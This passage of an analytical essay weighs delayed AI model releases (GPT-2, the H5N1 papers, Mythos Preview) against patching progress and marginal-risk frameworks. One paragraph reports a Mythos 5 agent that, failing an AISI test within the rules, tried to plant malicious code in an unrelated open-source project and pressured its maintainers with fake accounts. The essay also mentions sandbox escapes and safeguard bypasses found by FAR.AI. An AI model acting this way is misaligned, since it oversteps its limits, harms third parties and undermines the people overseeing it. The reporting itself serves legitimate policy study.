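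Defenders gained when they had the new model and attackers still had the previous one. Withholding a model from everyone gave defenders no advantage. When both sides always received the newest model together, attacks became more frequent as the models improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while defenders ended up little better off. Better models sped up both sides' work, but users installed patches as slowly as before.

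For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best window before public release was 24 weeks. In their model, this cut attack frequency from 0.34 with immediate release to 0.27. But the window was only 12 weeks when they modelled one flaw instead of two, and its length also depends on how heavily they penalised delay. They obtained the models' success rates by asking GPT-5.1 to play five kinds of security expert, which is weaker evidence than watching real defenders and attackers.

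Their most doubtful assumption is that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer releases the model. A 168-day window starting at Anthropic's announcement would have ended on 22 September 2026. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and according to Z.ai's own tests, it was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Commey's approach allows for independent releases like this, so it is the better guide to how long a window remains useful.

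### Measuring risk against what already exists

The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open-weight models should measure marginal risk, not just show that a model can do something harmful. For example, a model that only repeats what is already in an encyclopaedia adds little risk.

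Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six was enough to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, although the gaps did not make the studies wrong.

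Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open-weight image generators had made these much easier to produce and defences were poor. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They made that judgement two years before Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence about models that can build exploits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

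Comparing a model only with its rivals can also be misleading. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six developers' safety policies took competitors' models into account in some way. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a rival had a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues argued that this avoids adding misuse risk only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

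Small increases can also build up. If ten successive releases each raised the number of serious attacks by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, although no single release would look alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore asks developers to say whether they are comparing a new model with the AI already available or with a world without modern AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a limit on tolerable risk.

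Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should disregard the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with a strict marginal-risk test. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, another developer could argue that releasing similar weights would add little risk, and it might be right about that one release. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them.

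## What safety work was done in the time gained?

OpenAI used the GPT-2 delay mostly to study misuse. Officials used the pause in H5N1 research to write laboratory rules, and Anthropic's partners spent the Mythos delay finding and fixing software flaws. Much of this work was unfinished when other groups reached the same capability. Hardly any of it was alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

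### GPT-2: studies of misuse and a detector

In August 2019, OpenAI named four research partners that were studying the unreleased full-size model. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether people believed its text. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so unselected text would probably have seemed less credible.

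A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models could write propaganda for all four ideologies. Detection software was not very accurate on this text, although it could give experts reasonable grounds for suspicion. The University of Texas studied whether detectors still worked after someone had retrained the model, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. OpenAI ran its own tests for gender, racial and religious bias and published its findings in a summary of the model's weaknesses, but admitted that these tests were not comprehensive.

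OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, because people write most text. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, a detector that was right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would flag 95 of those 100, along with 495 articles that people had written.

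Cornell's first results were out by August, about when the Brown University students released OpenGPT-2, a near-equivalent of the withheld model. The detector came out in November, at least 68 days after anyone could download OpenGPT-2.

None of these studies depended on withholding the model from the public. The four partners needed the weights, which a public release would have given to them and many other groups. But the delay let OpenAI use the results in deciding whether to publish it. Cornell found the full model barely more convincing than the version released in August, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model.

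Vanya Cohen of the OpenGPT-2 team complained that withholding slowed countermeasures more than replication. He told MIT Technology Review that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising their own text. OpenAI's detector is a partial counterexample, because it was a different kind of network and was trained only on text samples. But OpenAI also found that detectors became less accurate after someone retrained the language model. Outsiders needed the weights to study that problem on the full model, so Cohen was right about this part of the research.

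The delay also led to a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models and to talks about publication norms at the Partnership on AI. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had helped build Grover, praised the intention but doubted that the fanfare was warranted.

### H5N1: rules for laboratories

The US government issued its first policy on reviewing dual-use research in March 2012, while both H5N1 papers were still unpublished. Its power to do this came from funding the research, so it could have issued the policy even if the papers had been public.

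The year-long pause in experiments was more useful. In July 2012 the World Health Organization published guidance on controlling the risks of such work. In February 2013 the US health department adopted seven conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Two of the conditions were that no safer method could answer the question and that the department expected researchers to be able to share the results widely.

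Officials could have written these rules while experiments continued, but other laboratories might then have made transmissible viruses under the old rules. The United States set its conditions about three months before Chen Hualan's team in Harbin published comparable results, though those conditions did not bind a Chinese laboratory working without American money.

Several issues were still unresolved when work resumed. Canada required the highest level of laboratory containment for transmissible H5N1, while the United States accepted the second highest with extra precautions. Scientists still disagreed about whether the benefits justified the experiments, and the US government paused new funding again in 2014. No one had built the system for sharing restricted details that the biosecurity board had asked for.

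### Mythos: more flaws than people could fix

Project Glasswing's members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times greater, because only some members had answered its survey.

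No public count shows how many of the 129,000 the members fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part. There are some individual reports. For example, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

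Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. Earlier totals appear in a mailing-list post, Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
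|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |

*The totals cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models.*

Only 12% of reported flaws had a patch by November, up from 6% in May. Human review was the bottleneck. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed that 94.2% were real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) puts the company's pace at about 6,000 reviews in six months. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 28,000 possible flaws it had neither checked nor reported would take more than two years.

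The maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded too. As early as May, some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. In October, Anthropic began offering free scans to projects on request. Curl's maintainers published 34 of the resulting reports. They rejected 19, rated six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

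That count of curl's reports comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which judged the project's record damning. VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. This probably understates the progress, because Anthropic's dashboard total rose by 208 over the same two months, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But the mismatch supports a complaint that the security specialist Bruce Schneier made after the May update. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that outsiders had to take Anthropic's figures on trust.

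Glasswing's members needed access to a strong model, but it is less clear how much of their work depended on attackers not having one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits its results partly to better models and partly to better ways of steering and combining them. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. These customers patched faster than the open-source projects, largely because they were fixing their own code. Much of the patching could therefore have happened without Mythos. The delay mattered more for flaws that attackers could not have exploited with existing models.

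### How long did patches take to reach users?

Anthropic reported in its May update that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. It also measures only the time until a patch exists, and Anthropic warns that counting a flaw as patched doesn't mean people have installed the patch.

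Landolt and colleagues assumed that users take about nine weeks to install a patch. On that assumption, a patch had to be ready by late June to reach everyone before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Anthropic had counted only 421 open-source patches even by early September, so at most 8% of the flaws it had reported by November could have been patched in time.

Some software gets fixes to users much faster. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study, describes Firefox as close to the best case for defenders. The browser downloads fixes automatically and needs only a restart to apply them, and Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Mozilla still normally keeps the details of a flaw private for several months after fixing it, because some users are slow to update.

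Software companies usually publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic plans to cut the period to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period pressures slow companies but also gives volunteers less time. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed must not override a process that depends on people and trust.

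### Who was left out?

Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 members and had about 200 from June. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it still listed maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers among the groups it wanted to add next. Many maintainers therefore received reports from a model they could not use themselves. The general models were a poor substitute because their safeguards block most security work, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges.

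Anthropic widened access on 21 August, 136 days after it announced Mythos Preview. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced the model's availability through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, and a $35 million fund for open-source software. But Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 a week earlier and was due to publish its weights a week later. Defenders who first got access in August therefore had almost no head start over anyone waiting for GLM-5.3.

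The US government tried to speed up the later stages of the work with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. It sits in the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies and open-source groups take part voluntarily. Cybersecurity Dive explains that Gold Eagle could tell developers which flaws to patch first, help industrial operators with systems they can't patch, and publicise users' fixes for old, unsupported software. These measures would help with the real bottleneck, but companies first have to trust the government with their findings, as GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes. There is no public evidence yet that Gold Eagle has made patches reach users sooner.

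In October, six months after launching Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### What happened as the window closed?

So many serious flaws came to light in October 2026 that security specialists called it "Black October". Researchers had used AI models to find the two best known, which were about ten years old and affected PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, at first said it had seen nobody exploiting them. Five days later it listed them as under attack and gave federal agencies three days to fix their systems, as Lake (2026) reported in Fortune's *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*.

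*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total of disclosed flaws had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the 2025 figure. This total is at most evidence of risk, and it also reflects defenders' success, since people can start fixing a flaw once they know about it.

The attacks on PHP are evidence of harm, or at least of attempts to cause it. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports more such evidence, Google's finding that exploitations had almost doubled. Neither shows that withholding Mythos for longer would have helped. Attackers exploited the PHP flaws after researchers had disclosed them, and HaystackID describes an attack that used an AI agent in late May, three months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck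 traced to Anthropic.

Hurried patches may have caused the outages that hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US aviation regulator and others in one week of November, according to reporting cited by Hendrix and Faler.

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos's weights in April. In his view, GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little had visibly changed in the month or so since its release. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely but nervously stood by this argument. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to safety advocates who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

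His test is weaker than it looks. GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had been patching for more than four months, so its quiet first weeks don't show what would have happened if the same weights had been released in April. Epoch AI also rated GLM-5.3's overall security skills below those of Mythos Preview. But people who predicted a catastrophe from open weights at this level have not been proved right either.

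Epoch AI's study of Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users gives a better idea of the remaining risk. Lambert describes one attack that GLM-5.3 built, a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and Epoch AI harmed nobody, so this is only evidence of risk. But Firefox updates itself almost weekly, and attackers have much more time to exploit software that updates more slowly.

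### Did any delay help alignment research?

None of the delays clearly gave useful time to alignment research, which deals with models that do harm nobody asked for. Patches and misuse filters protect people from human attackers, not from this kind of harm. The 2019 bias tests on GPT-2 came closest to alignment research, but they measured prejudice in the model's text rather than what the model would do if it could act.

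Anthropic spent part of the Mythos delay strengthening its safeguards against misuse, until it was ready to release Fable 5. This is probably the clearest case of a developer using a delay to finish safeguards before general release. The safeguards protected only Anthropic's model, though, and OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April.

Testers learned something about alignment while Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5. In July, when an agent running the model could not solve one of AISI's security tests within the rules, it tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused, and AISI reported no real-world harm. In November, Kovacs reported that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test models.

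Withholding contributed little to either. Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, was already on general sale by July. Anthropic can replace a flawed version for all its customers because it hosts the model, and it could do this no matter how early it started selling access.

Holding back a finished model also doesn't stop its developer from training the next one. Anthropic had a stronger model ready two months after it announced Mythos Preview. If alignment researchers need to solve a problem before much more capable systems exist, a slower release of the current system gives them no extra time.

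### What closed weights cost outside researchers

Safety researchers outside the leading companies can learn a lot from a hosted model by sending it requests. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any request. But without the weights, researchers can't examine the calculations inside the network, and can retrain the model only as far as its developer allows. They need to do both to study, for example, why a model deceives its users or whether safety training survives later changes.

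For that work they mostly use open-weight models, which are usually three to ten months behind. The results may not apply to the strongest models, which could have different problems. If a developer also restricts access to the running system, most researchers can't even send it requests. For this reason, Lee and colleagues had to leave Google's Imagen out of their comparison of image generators. Nobody can say how much safety research these restrictions have prevented, because studies that never started leave no record.

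A developer can reduce this problem by sharing the weights with vetted researchers, as the Grover team did, but sharing them widely risks a leak like LLaMA's.
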